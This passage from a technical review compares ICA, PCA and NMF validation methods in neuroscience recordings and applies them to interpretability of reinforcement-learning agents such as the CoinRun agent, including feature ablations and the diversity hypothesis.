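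Another remedy is to remove the slow fluctuations. Applying the same filter to every sensor changes the sources S but not the mixing matrix A, so a researcher can estimate A from the filtered data, then use it to unmix the original recording. A simple high-pass filter replaces each value with its change since the previous sample. A more careful filter predicts each value from the signal's past and subtracts the prediction. The filtered sources are often more independent and less Gaussian, though the filter also amplifies fast noise. Smoothing, which many researchers routinely apply to reduce noise, makes bumps more likely.

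### Waves that nobody recorded

In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA has its own artifact, wave-like components that can appear even when the data contain no oscillation. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), a commentary on that work, Dyer and Kording note that this happens when signals are smooth in time or space, and when they consist of brief events shifted in time.

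A minimal case can be solved exactly. Suppose many neurons each produce independent random noise, and we smooth each signal slightly by averaging every two adjacent values. After rescaling, each value has variance 1, a covariance of 0.5 with its two neighbors and 0 with everything else. The time course v of a principal component must then satisfy

vₜ + 0.5(vₜ₋₁ + vₜ₊₁) = λvₜ

with v equal to zero just before the first sample and just after the last. The solutions for a recording of T samples are

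vₜ = sin(πkt/(T + 1)), with λ = 1 + cos(πk/(T + 1))

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The component with the most variance is half a wave, the next is a full wave, and the next is one and a half. Plotting the second against the first even gives a closed loop, as if the neurons passed through a cycle of states and returned to the start. None of the neurons oscillates, and they have nothing to do with one another.

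More smoothing changes the values of λ and shifts more of the variance to the slowest waves. The principal components are waves, with some distortion at the ends, whenever the covariance between two points depends only on the distance between them. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the principal components of such systems to the waves of Fourier analysis, and their variances to the strength of each wave in the data. Very different datasets can therefore have similar principal components, as Dyer and Kording point out.

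### Surrogate data for an agent's episode

The activations of a game-playing agent are also smooth in time, because consecutive frames look almost alike. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, an episode lasts 1,000 frames, and the situation on the screen changes about every 20 frames. The episode contains only about 50 situations for 256 dimensions, so ICA can produce a component that switches on during any one of them. A researcher who watches the video will see something happening at that moment, perhaps an enemy appearing, and may conclude that the component detects enemies. PCA would probably return a component that rises and falls once per episode, which could be mistaken for a representation of progress through the level.

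Agents have the advantage that new data are easy to collect. Applying a component's weights to fresh episodes will expose a bump, because its peak arose by chance and is unlikely to recur. A component that really detects enemies should switch on again when one appears. This test helps less with slow waves, since new episodes are just as smooth.

Surrogate data can show how much of a result is due to smoothness alone. Surrogates are artificial recordings that keep some properties of the original recording and destroy the one the researcher wants to test. If they produce equally good components, the component found in the original recording is not evidence of that property.

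A standard way to make them uses the Fourier transform, which writes a signal as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The amplitudes determine how smooth the signal is. Shifting each wave's phase by a random amount and summing the waves gives a new signal that is just as smooth but peaks in different places. The researcher can use the same random shifts for every neuron or draw new ones for each.

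| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the frames, in the same order for all neurons | Correlations between neurons | Smoothness |
| Random phases, the same for all neurons | Smoothness, correlations between neurons | Isolated events and other non-Gaussian structure |
| Random phases, different for each neuron | Each neuron's smoothness | Correlations between neurons as well |
| Shift each neuron in time by a random amount, wrapping around at the end | Each neuron's smoothness and exact values | The alignment between neurons |
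| Take each neuron from a different episode | Smoothness, values and any trend since the start of an episode | Moment-to-moment relations between neurons |

Shuffling the frames is useless for ICA because the method ignores the order of the samples and returns the same components with their time courses scrambled. Shuffling each neuron separately changes the result, but it removes the smoothness of each neuron's activity over time, which makes the chance level look far too low.

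For a suspected bump, the suitable surrogate uses the same random phases for all neurons. A researcher could run ICA on several hundred such surrogates, record the highest kurtosis in each, and trust only components whose kurtosis exceeds 95% of these values. For a slow wave, the surrogates should keep each neuron's smoothness but break the relations between neurons. If these surrogates produce the same wave with the same share of the variance, the wave reflects only smoothness.

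Randomizing phases pushes the distribution of values toward a Gaussian and gives negative values to neurons that can't go below zero. Almost any real layer would then look more non-Gaussian than its surrogates, even if its components were wrong. Time shifts and swapped episodes avoid this problem, so they suit non-negative activations better.

### What ICA selects

In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that the two most widely used ICA algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, succeed on fMRI because they handle sparse components well, not because they select for independence. They saw no physical reason for the maps of different brain processes to be independent.

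The recordings came from people looking at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and shoes, whose response patterns overlap heavily. ICA on the original recordings found one component that followed the pictures in general but none that followed a single category. The researchers then spliced together the blocks for each category and ran ICA on each category separately. Matching the resulting maps with maps from held-out data identified the category 82% of the time for FastICA and 89% for Infomax, compared with 96% for the original, non-ICA analysis. When they excluded the voxels that responded most to either of the categories being compared, accuracy was still 73% for FastICA and 80% for Infomax. The algorithms had captured fine spatial detail even though the independence assumption was surely false.

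To find out why, Daubechies and colleagues built images by mixing two components, once in equal parts and once in a ratio of 3 to 7. Each component had a rectangular box of active voxels with values around 2, on a background with values around −1. Changing the size of the boxes changed the sparsity, and moving them changed the dependence. Two boxes are independent if one covers the same share of the other as it does of the whole image. For example, if they cover 10% and 20% of the image, they must overlap in 2% of it. The algorithms separated small boxes well even when the boxes were somewhat dependent, but failed on larger boxes even when those were independent. The team concluded that sparsity mattered more than independence.

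Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that changing the size of a box also changes the distribution of its component's values. With medium and large boxes, the distribution has two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero. Default Infomax assumes a single peak and heavy tails, and the form of FastICA used here relies on kurtosis, so both should fail on such components whether or not sparsity matters.

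Calhoun and colleagues drew independent samples from the same distributions, mixed them with random matrices and tested four algorithms: the two original ones, Infomax with a setting for light-tailed sources, and ICA-EBM, which adapts to many distributions. They added a very large box, chosen to maximize kurtosis. The table gives the separation error, which ranges from 0 to 1, with values below 0.1 considered good.

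| Box | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, default | Infomax, light tails | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The two original algorithms did best on the very large box, which was almost the least sparse by the 2009 paper's definition. ICA-EBM separated the sources at every box size. This is strong evidence that the failures came from a mismatch between algorithm and distribution.

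The result for the very large box is less decisive than it looks because it depends on how sparsity is defined. For these distributions, kurtosis peaks when the box covers about 95% of the image. Most voxels are then "active", and the few background voxels are the exceptions. If sparsity means that few voxels differ from the usual level, this image is very sparse. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of sparsity is ambiguous and that the 2009 paper uses two definitions.

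They also corrected a claim about a standard demonstration of ICA. Daubechies and colleagues had described its sources as Gaussian but sparse, which would have been remarkable, since ICA can't separate two Gaussian sources. But each source switches at random between two Gaussian distributions with different variances. If the variances are 1 and 9 and each applies half the time, the excess kurtosis is

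3 × (1² + 9²)/2 ÷ 5² − 3 = 1.92

so the sources are clearly non-Gaussian.

Calhoun and colleagues are convincing about the boxes, but their sources were independent by construction, so the experiment can't show that brain maps are independent. The original objection, that nothing in the brain requires spatial independence, still stands. The box design couldn't explain why ICA works because changing the size of the box altered both the sparsity and the shape of the distribution. Claims about why SAEs work face the same difficulty. Finding interpretable latents with an SAE doesn't establish that the network's features are sparse unless someone has varied the sparsity and kept everything else the same.

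### Repeated and resampled runs

ICA algorithms start from a random guess and can stop at different answers. Himberg and Hyvärinen's program ICASSO uses this to find out which components are reliable:

1. It runs ICA many times. Each run starts from a new random guess, uses a new bootstrap sample (a dataset of the same size, drawn from the original with repetition), or both.
2. It computes the similarity of every pair of components from all the runs, as the absolute value of their correlation.
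3. It groups similar components into clusters.
4. It scores each cluster by its average internal similarity minus its average similarity to components outside it. A perfect cluster scores close to 1.
5. The user inspects the clusters and can take the most central member of each as the final estimate.

Rerunning ICA from new starting points tests whether the algorithm gives consistent results, and rerunning it on bootstrap samples tests whether there are enough data. ICASSO users must choose the number of clusters themselves. Himberg and Hyvärinen tried several automatic criteria on one MEG dataset, which gave between 2 and 21 clusters.

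Bootstrapping is good at exposing spikes but bad at exposing bumps. A spike that depends on a single sample can't appear in the roughly 37% of bootstrap datasets that omit that sample. But a bump 10 samples wide disappears completely only if all 10 are missing, which happens in about one in 22,000 datasets. Drawing long blocks of consecutive samples instead of single ones would make the test much stricter for slow signals.

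### Components shared across datasets

ICASSO ranks components but doesn't give the probability that a match arose by chance. Hyvärinen developed a significance test for this, and *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) extended it to spatial ICA. The method runs ICA separately on each person's data and accepts a component if it appears in similar form in at least two people.

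The null hypothesis is that whitening worked but the rest of the analysis returned a random rotation for each person. This covers both a complete failure of ICA and people whose brains have nothing in common. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, in *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging*, give the formula for comparing columns of the mixing matrix. If γ is the similarity of two columns in d dimensions, then under the null hypothesis

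t = γ√(d − 1)/√(1 − γ²)

follows Student's t-distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. In 48 dimensions, chance similarities are typically around 1/√48, or 0.14.

Maps from spatial ICA need a different calculation because neighboring voxels have similar values. A map with 10,000 voxels may contain only a few hundred independent values, and treating all the voxels as independent would make chance matches seem much rarer than they are. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar estimate the maps' effective dimension as 1 divided by the average squared similarity between different people's components. An average of 0.005, for example, gives an effective dimension of 200. Random rotations don't change the average, so the program doesn't need to simulate them. The average includes genuine matches, which if anything makes the test stricter.

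The test must also account for the number of comparisons. Ten people form 45 pairs, and each person has 48 components, so the method performs 48 × 45 = 2,160 tests. Each test uses a component's best match among 48 candidates, so the null distribution is that of the largest of 48 chance similarities. To keep the probability of even one false cluster below 5%, the program starts a cluster only if the match's p-value is below 0.05/2,160, or about 0.00002.

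Adding another person's component to an existing cluster is a less serious claim, so the threshold is looser. With r people in total, a cluster of c members has c(r − c) outside connections that could bring in a false member. At a threshold of α, the expected number of false additions per true member is at most α(r − c). Setting α to 0.05/(r − 2) keeps this number at or below 0.05. For 10 people, that threshold is about 0.006.

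In simulations with a target false-cluster rate of 10%, the actual rate stayed near or below 10% except with heavy-tailed noise, where it reached 15%. On resting-state fMRI from 10 people, the strictest way of forming clusters found 36 clusters, containing 149 of the 480 components (31%). Keeping 75 dimensions per person instead of 48 raised that share to 49%. The number of dimensions kept therefore affects which components pass, and a component that fails may still be real. It could belong to only one person, or ICA could have split it differently in different people.

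The test doesn't require several people. In the notes to the program, Hyvärinen, in *ISCTEST*, suggests splitting a single dataset in two and running ICA on each half. For an agent, the halves should contain different episodes, because alternate frames from one episode would be nearly identical and share the same bumps. Components from two separately trained agents need another approach. Their neurons don't correspond, so the researcher would have to show both agents the same frames and compare the components' time courses. (Repeated training of SAEs raises similar questions and has a literature of its own.)

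### The dipole criterion

EEG offers a check based on physics. When the cells in a small patch of cortex are active together, their currents add up to something close to a current dipole, a tiny battery with a position and a direction. The skull and scalp blur its field into a smooth, predictable pattern. Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, used this to judge components. For each component's scalp map a, a program searches for the dipole whose predicted map g fits best and computes the residual variance

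‖a − g‖²/‖a‖²

A component counts as dipolar if this is below a chosen threshold, such as 5%.

This is largely independent evidence, because ICA does not use the positions of the electrodes or the physics of the head. Swapping the electrode labels would give the same components but ruin the fits. Delorme and colleagues compared 22 algorithms on 13 recordings with 71 channels. Algorithms that made the time courses more independent also tended to return more dipolar maps. PCA did worst, but it is at a disadvantage because it forces the maps to be perpendicular, while the maps of nearby patches of cortex overlap. The correlation across algorithms supports the idea that maximizing independence brings ICA closer to compact sources in the brain.

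A dipolar map doesn't guarantee a source in the brain, though. Eye movements also produce nearly dipolar fields, so the researcher has to check where the fitted dipole lies. The criterion can also reject real brain activity, for example when matching areas in the two hemispheres are active together and the fit needs two dipoles. Networks have no comparable physical law for the direction of a genuine feature, so the criterion has no direct equivalent for SAE latents.

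### Stable artifacts

In the MEG recording that Himberg and Hyvärinen analyzed, the most stable components came mostly from sources other than the brain. The top two followed eye movements, and the third followed the heartbeat. Two others came from the muscles used in biting, and the seventh from a digital watch. The fourth was just as reliable but unexplained.

ICA correctly isolated the watch's signal. The watch is a real source, separate from everything else in the recording, so an ideal method would find it every time. Finding the signal consistently therefore does not show that it comes from the brain. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar say their test has the same limit, since nothing in it favors brain activity over artifacts.

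One way to identify equipment artifacts is to scan a phantom, an inanimate test object. A component that appears in scans of both the phantom and a person can't be evidence of thought. Ylipaavalniemi, Mattila and colleagues (2006) applied ICA to fMRI scans of a phantom in *Brains and phantoms*, and advised researchers to take its artificial signals into account when interpreting scans of people.

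Phantom oscillations are harder to detect because they have no source, in the brain or outside it. Repeated runs don't help, because PCA gives the same answer every time. New data don't help much either. In the smoothed-noise example, any two recordings of the same length have the same sine waves as their principal components, given enough neurons. Suppose a researcher applied Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's test to 48 such waves from each of two recordings. Each wave would match one wave in the other recording perfectly and be perpendicular to the remaining 47. The average squared similarity would be 1/48, the same as for random rotations in 48 dimensions, so the average would not look unusual and all 48 waves would be classed as significant. Surrogates with separate random phases for each neuron would show that the waves are phantoms, because they would produce the same waves.

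## A video-game agent: NMF features in CoinRun

A researcher can remove a component from a game-playing agent's network and let the agent play thousands of games without it, a test that EEG and fMRI do not allow. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues ran this test on features they had found with NMF in an agent for the video game CoinRun. They also found signs that such features appear only when an agent trains on many different levels.

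### The game and the network

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and runs and jumps toward a coin at the right end, avoiding buzzsaws, lava and moving enemies. Its only reward comes from reaching the coin. Each level has a randomly generated layout, but all levels use the same small set of images.

The agent receives one 64 × 64 color image at a time and has no memory, so it can't work out its speed by comparing images. The game therefore paints two squares in the top left corner of each image, and their shades show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed.

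The network begins with five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and the output of one filter at all positions forms a channel. Hilton and colleagues focused on the third layer, which has 32 channels, because they had much more trouble finding interpretable features in the others. Each position in this layer depends on a patch of 24 × 24 pixels. The network has two outputs: a policy, which gives a probability for each of nine actions, and a value function, which estimates the agent's chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for the time it will take. After about two billion steps of training, the agent failed on roughly one level in 200.

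### Positions as samples

To build a data matrix, the team recorded a few thousand images from the agent's games. Each position in each image is a separate sample of 32 numbers, one per channel. If the layer has 32 × 32 positions, 3,000 images give about three million samples. In the factorization WH, each column of W is a direction with one weight per channel, and each row of H gives that direction's activity at every position in every image.

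This arrangement helps NMF separate objects that always occur together. Every level ends with a coin and a wall, so the two appear in the same images, but their channels can peak at different positions and therefore in different samples. The drawback is that NMF has no information about where on the screen a sample came from.

The team labeled each direction by looking at the image patches where it was most active. A factorization into 16 directions produced some for coins, buzzsaws and boxes, but many for walls, the ends of platforms and the edges of the screen.

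### Factorizing effects on the value function

NMF assigns its components to whatever makes the channels most active, even if the network hardly uses it. Hilton and colleagues found more relevant features by estimating how much each activation contributed to the value function and factorizing these contributions, called attributions.

Let a be the layer's activations for one image, and F(a) the resulting value. A simple estimate of each activation's contribution to F, called its attribution, multiplies the activation by its gradient, the rate at which F changes as that activation grows. This fails when the effect levels off. Suppose there is only one channel, F(a) = min(a, 1), and the activation is 2. A small change in a does not affect F, so the gradient and the attribution are both 0, even though the channel has raised the value from 0 to 1.

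The team used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from zero activation to a:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct attribution of 1. The attributions for an image always add up to F(a) − F(0).

Some attributions are negative because a buzzsaw, for example, lowers the agent's chances of success. To keep the matrix non-negative, the team split each sample into two, one with the positive attributions and one with the absolute values of the negative ones.

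Using attributions instead of activations can change which channel adds more error when NMF leaves it out. Suppose the edge of a platform activates one channel at strength 5, and each unit raises the value by 0.001. A coin activates another channel at strength 1, and each unit raises the value by 0.02. With activations, leaving out the platform channel adds 25 times as much squared error as leaving out the coin channel. The attributions are 0.005 for the platform and 0.02 for the coin, so using them instead means that leaving out the coin channel adds 16 times as much squared error as leaving out the platform channel.

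With only four components, attribution-based NMF found directions for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Hilton and colleagues compared these with the first four of the 16 activation-based directions, which responded to walls, the end of a platform, and the speed squares or left edge of the screen. A fairer comparison would also factorize the activations into four components, which might not resemble any four of the 16.

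### Removing the buzzsaw feature

To make the agent blind to a feature with direction v, the team edited the weights of the next layer so that it first multiplies its input by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

This removes the part of the activations that lies along v and keeps the rest. If v is (1, 0), for example, activations of (3, 4) become (0, 4). The team removed the buzzsaw direction from one copy of the agent and the direction for enemies moving left from another. They also tested the original agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. Each test covered 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage that the agent failed, by cause.

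| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit raised failures from buzzsaws about 34-fold without making other kinds of failure more common. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the direction to avoid buzzsaws. It also shows that a feature found through the value function can affect the policy, since the policy controls the agent's jumps.

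Hilton and colleagues report that neither edit measurably affected the agent's other abilities, but this is less accurate for the enemy edit, after which failures from enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97. They note that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have misjudged an enemy that was moving left and hit it after it turned. The edited feature direction might also carry some information about enemies in general. Recording which way each enemy moved in the second before the collision would help decide between these explanations.

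The row for invisible buzzsaws shows that the edit was incomplete. When the agent can't see buzzsaws, it fails on 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit raised that failure rate from 0.37% to 12.76%, only 39% of the increase caused by making buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways to detect them. The team repeated the edit with further directions, but couldn't get beyond about 50% blindness without damaging other abilities. Without the invisible-buzzsaw test, the edit could easily have been mistaken for complete removal.

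The two edits partly serve as controls for each other, because each mainly increased the kind of failure that matched its label. Removing each of the 32 channels in turn would be a more thorough control. If removing any one of several unlabeled channels caused as many buzzsaw failures as removing the labeled direction, the evidence for the label would be weaker.

Replacing one feature with another tests a more specific prediction than removing a feature. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a CoinRun agent with memory, describes replacing the agent's buzzsaw direction with its box direction. Boxes are safe to land on, and after the swap the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. The draft gives no numbers, so for now this is only a promising design.

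### The coin that the agent ignored

Hilton and colleagues do not report an edit for the coin feature, and later experiments suggest that removing it would have made little difference. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and then tested with the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, and Hilton and colleagues' published agent did the same in the modified game. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, barely more than the 55.50% for a program that just cycled through three rightward moves.

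The value function responded to the coin no more than the policy did. In 950 images from the 2021 experiments, the estimated value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference. This seems to conflict with the positive attribution that Hilton and colleagues found for coins. Their discussion of correlated features suggests how both findings could be true. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both work equally well on ordinary levels. A positive attribution for one feature therefore doesn't show how much the value would change if only that object moved.

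The researchers also repeated the NMF analysis on games with moved coins and found no direction that responded to coins alone. Several responded to coins and also to buzzsaws or colored ground. But the researchers used a version of the game without the speed squares and chose new directions instead of following the original coin direction, so it is unclear what caused the change.

In another test, they made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value was highest just before the wall, yet the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a decomposition based on the value function can miss features that drive the policy. Factorizing attributions to the action probabilities as well would address this.

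### More levels, more interpretable features

Hilton and colleagues noticed that the third layer seemed to represent objects and their locations, which CoinRun randomizes. Earlier layers seemed to store memorized color patterns, and later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to interpret. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level.

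To test it, they trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels, ranging from 100 to 100,000 levels. Attribution-based NMF extracted eight features from every agent. Two researchers independently scored the features on whether they consistently focused on the same objects and whether their effects on the value function made sense. The table shows the two agents' average success on new levels and the range of scores across the four combinations of agent and rater.

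| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable, range (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 4–53 | 20 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 6–23 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 10–21 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 24–45 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 54–90 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 75–90 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 70–96 | 84 |

The overall trend is large, but individual ratings are unreliable. For one of the agents with 100 training levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The team also notes that raters, who were not shown the number of levels, could sometimes guess it because the estimated value rises more smoothly when an agent has memorized its levels. They add that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have biased the result. They call the data primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

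The scoring rule also makes the result harder to interpret. An agent that has memorized its levels may use background objects to track its progress. A feature that reliably detects such an object would lose points because, under the rule, backgrounds should not affect the value, even though the feature accurately describes the network. Scoring consistency and sensible effects separately would show how much each contributes to the trend.

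Some evidence also suggests that the hypothesis needs refining. Feature visualization, which searches for an input image that strongly activates a chosen channel, produced only shapeless clouds of color for this agent. The team tried to fix this by making the visual details more varied, using randomly generated images of the game's objects for training, but it didn't help.

There appears to be no direct replication of the rating experiment. The experiments with moved coins test a related question, whether varied training changes what an agent pursues. Training on thousands of different layouts did not teach the agents to seek the coin, but randomizing its position in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the basic failure and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. So the kind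 of variety matters as well as the amount, as the hypothesis predicts, but neither study rated features.

### Rank, reruns and a baseline

Neuroscientists would first ask how the team chose the number of components. The team used 16 for activations, four for an illustration and eight for the ratings, and reports no rule for choosing these numbers. The team's display shows whatever the chosen directions can't explain as a "residual" feature, which was sometimes large in unusual images. The 16 directions include two for the left ends of platforms, two for the right ends and two that involve buzzsaws. These might be split components, like the split cells in calcium imaging, or the network might have several detectors for the same object. The incomplete buzzsaw edit makes it plausible that the network has several detectors for buzzsaws.

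One of those buzzsaw directions, labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform," shows the risk of judging a feature by its strongest examples. Those examples all contain buzzsaws, but during play the direction often responds to platforms without one. Gauthier and colleagues' approach is to check every transient of a neuron. A researcher could likewise check every activation of this direction, because the game's program contains the location of each object.

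Some mismatches, however, could come from the network rather than the decomposition. For a single step, a yellow-brown background shape beside a wall raised the agent's estimated value from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network responded to it as if it were a coin. The analysis may have correctly described the network's error, whereas a false transient in calcium imaging is an error in the analysis itself.

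Besides rerunning NMF from new starting points, a researcher can retrain the agent and see whether the same features return. Hilton and colleagues trained two agents for each number of levels, but they compared only how interpretable the features were. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that retraining a maze agent with a different random seed could change which color channel of the image it used to detect its goal. Two agents may therefore succeed equally often on ordinary levels while detecting the goal in different ways.

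The agents trained on 100 levels are a rough baseline for the ratings. They have the same architecture and were analyzed the same way, but their average rating was only 20%, so the raters did not see meaning in everything. A stricter baseline would be NMF applied to an untrained network, because CoinRun has so few images that a random filter could easily respond to buzzsaws more than to anything else.

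### Directions close to single channels

Both activation-based and attribution-based NMF tended to return directions dominated by one channel, so removing the buzzsaw direction was close to switching off a single channel. Hilton and colleagues describe the method as picking out the most relevant channels. If no two channels are ever active in the same sample, the best factorization into K components copies the K channels with the most squared activity, so NMF would select channels without separating anything.

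The uniqueness proof for NMF assumes that each component has a channel of its own, and directions close to single channels nearly meet this condition. The proof also assumes that each component has a pure sample, one in which no other component is active, which a researcher could check by looking at H. Even if H contained these samples, the proof would apply only loosely, because eight components don't reproduce 32 channels exactly.

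The concentration on single channels may come partly from NMF itself. *CRAFT* (2022), which uses NMF to find concepts in image classifiers, notes that non-negativity encourages sparse factors. Running NMF on time-shifted surrogates could measure this effect. If the resulting directions are just as close to single channels, the concentration is no evidence that the network assigns objects to channels. The success of the edits is better evidence that it does. Cammarata, who developed the editing method for this study, has since argued that networks' own neurons are their interpretable parts, and this small network fits that view fairly well.

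A single channel can still have more than one meaning. The direction for coins also responded strongly to the square in the top left corner when the agent was running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers can separate the two signals by position. NMF can't separate them because both have the same direction, like two sources with parallel columns in the mixing matrix. Hilton and colleagues discovered the double meaning by finding the strongest example at each screen position. Running NMF separately on different regions of the screen could also find such cases.

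### Pure samples or generalization

Hilton and colleagues explain the diversity result through generalization. An agent trained on few levels can succeed by memorizing them, so it doesn't need to develop detectors that work on all levels. The uniqueness theorems suggest another possible explanation, which is that varied levels supply the pure samples NMF needs.

Each position in the third layer depends on a patch more than a third as wide as the screen, so many samples cover several objects. In a set of 100 levels, every buzzsaw might be next to a box. NMF could then return a blend of the two even if the network represented them separately. If 1% of levels contain a buzzsaw on its own, a set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of those levels, while a set of 10,000 almost certainly contains many.

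An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the training levels and the recorded levels independently:

| Agent trained on | Images recorded from | If generalization matters | If pure samples matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 levels | The same 100 levels | Few interpretable features | Few |
| 100 levels | 100,000 levels | Few | Many |
| 100,000 levels | 100 levels | Many | Few |
| 100,000 levels | 100,000 levels | Many | Many |

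An agent trained on only 100 levels often fails on new ones, so its games would show different situations from a stronger agent's. To avoid this, the researcher should record images from one strong agent and feed them to both networks, which is possible because neither network has memory. All four conditions should use the same number of images, and the raters should not see graphs of the value function.

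The pure-sample explanation applies only if the channels mix features that NMF must separate. The NMF directions lay so close to single channels that generalization probably matters more in this network. Training on varied levels could also encourage the network to keep objects in separate channels, much as widely scattered sources do in the autoencoders of Dorrell and colleagues. The experiment above would not distinguish this effect from generalization, but measuring how close the directions are to single channels for each number of training levels might.

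*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the effect of variety in simulated robots, whose true states are known. Inspired by the diversity conditions of nonlinear ICA, it examined how the variety of an agent's skills affected the match between its learned features and the robot's true states. The features closely followed the true states in the robots that received their states directly and in one that received only images. The image result is more informative because the other networks could have copied their inputs. But the paper varied the agent's skills rather than its levels, so it supports the general idea without replicating the CoinRun result.

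### Later decompositions of agents

Researchers have since applied NMF to other agents, including the chess network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). *Using Part-based Representations for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead builds non-negativity into the agent, training it to represent inputs as sums of parts. The paper notes that forcing the network's parameters to be non-negative can make training unstable. Even if training succeeds, it produces a new agent that is easier to interpret rather than explaining an existing one.

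Concept-based policy distillation also produces a new agent. In ordinary distillation, a second policy, the student, learns to imitate the choices of a trained policy, the teacher. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) adds concepts to this process so that a person can follow the student's decisions. If a student that receives only the concepts makes the same choices as the teacher, the concepts contain enough information for those choices, but the teacher may use them differently. In CoinRun, for example, a student with one buzzsaw detector could imitate the original agent almost perfectly on ordinary levels, although the agent has other ways to detect buzzsaws. Removing the detector from the student and the matching feature from the original agent, then comparing their failures, would reveal the difference.

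*Prism* (2026) takes the use of concepts further, in agents that play Go on a 7 × 7 board. It sorts the activations of a trained encoder into K clusters with k-means, then trains a new policy whose only input is the number of the current cluster. K-means is a strict form of matrix factorization in which each sample has exactly one active component, with strength 1. The clusters must therefore affect the new policy, but this again doesn't establish what role they play in the original agent.

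*Prism* also treats the cluster centers of separately trained agents as directly comparable because every encoder outputs 128 numbers. Equal length doesn't make them comparable, since reordering one encoder's neurons, along with the weights applied to their outputs, would move all its cluster centers without changing how its agent plays. A safer way to match clusters would be to show both agents the same board positions and check which clusters respond together.

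Two other approaches address questions raised by the CoinRun study. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe individual neurons in policy and value networks as combinations of concepts, a sensible method if single channels already carry much of the meaning. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains an SAE on an agent for a puzzle game, with a second objective that requires the latents to predict the scores the agent gives each action. Like attribution-based NMF, this favors features that matter to the output, but it uses the policy instead of the value function. Because the second objective rewards latents for predicting the agent's choices, it may itself produce matches with concepts such as "selected shape". Training the same SAE without that objective would show which matches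 depend on it.

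## Board-game networks: checking features against known game states

The two researchers who rated CoinRun features sometimes disagreed widely about the same agent. In a board game, a program can do much of the rating. If a latent seems to fire when a knight is on f3, the program can go through every position where the latent fired and count how many had a knight on that square.

Neuroscientists similarly compare neural signals with recorded behavior, but a camera captures only part of what an animal does, and neural responses vary too much to judge one by one. The state of a game is complete and has no measurement error, so researchers can score every activation separately. They can also set up any position they want to test. The state is ground truth about the board but not about which features the network formed, so a match is evidence of external agreement, not of recovery.

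### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network takes in a position and returns move probabilities and an expected result, which a search program uses to choose a move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in this network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of their concepts came from the evaluation code of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and the team wrote 116 more, including some for pins and forks.

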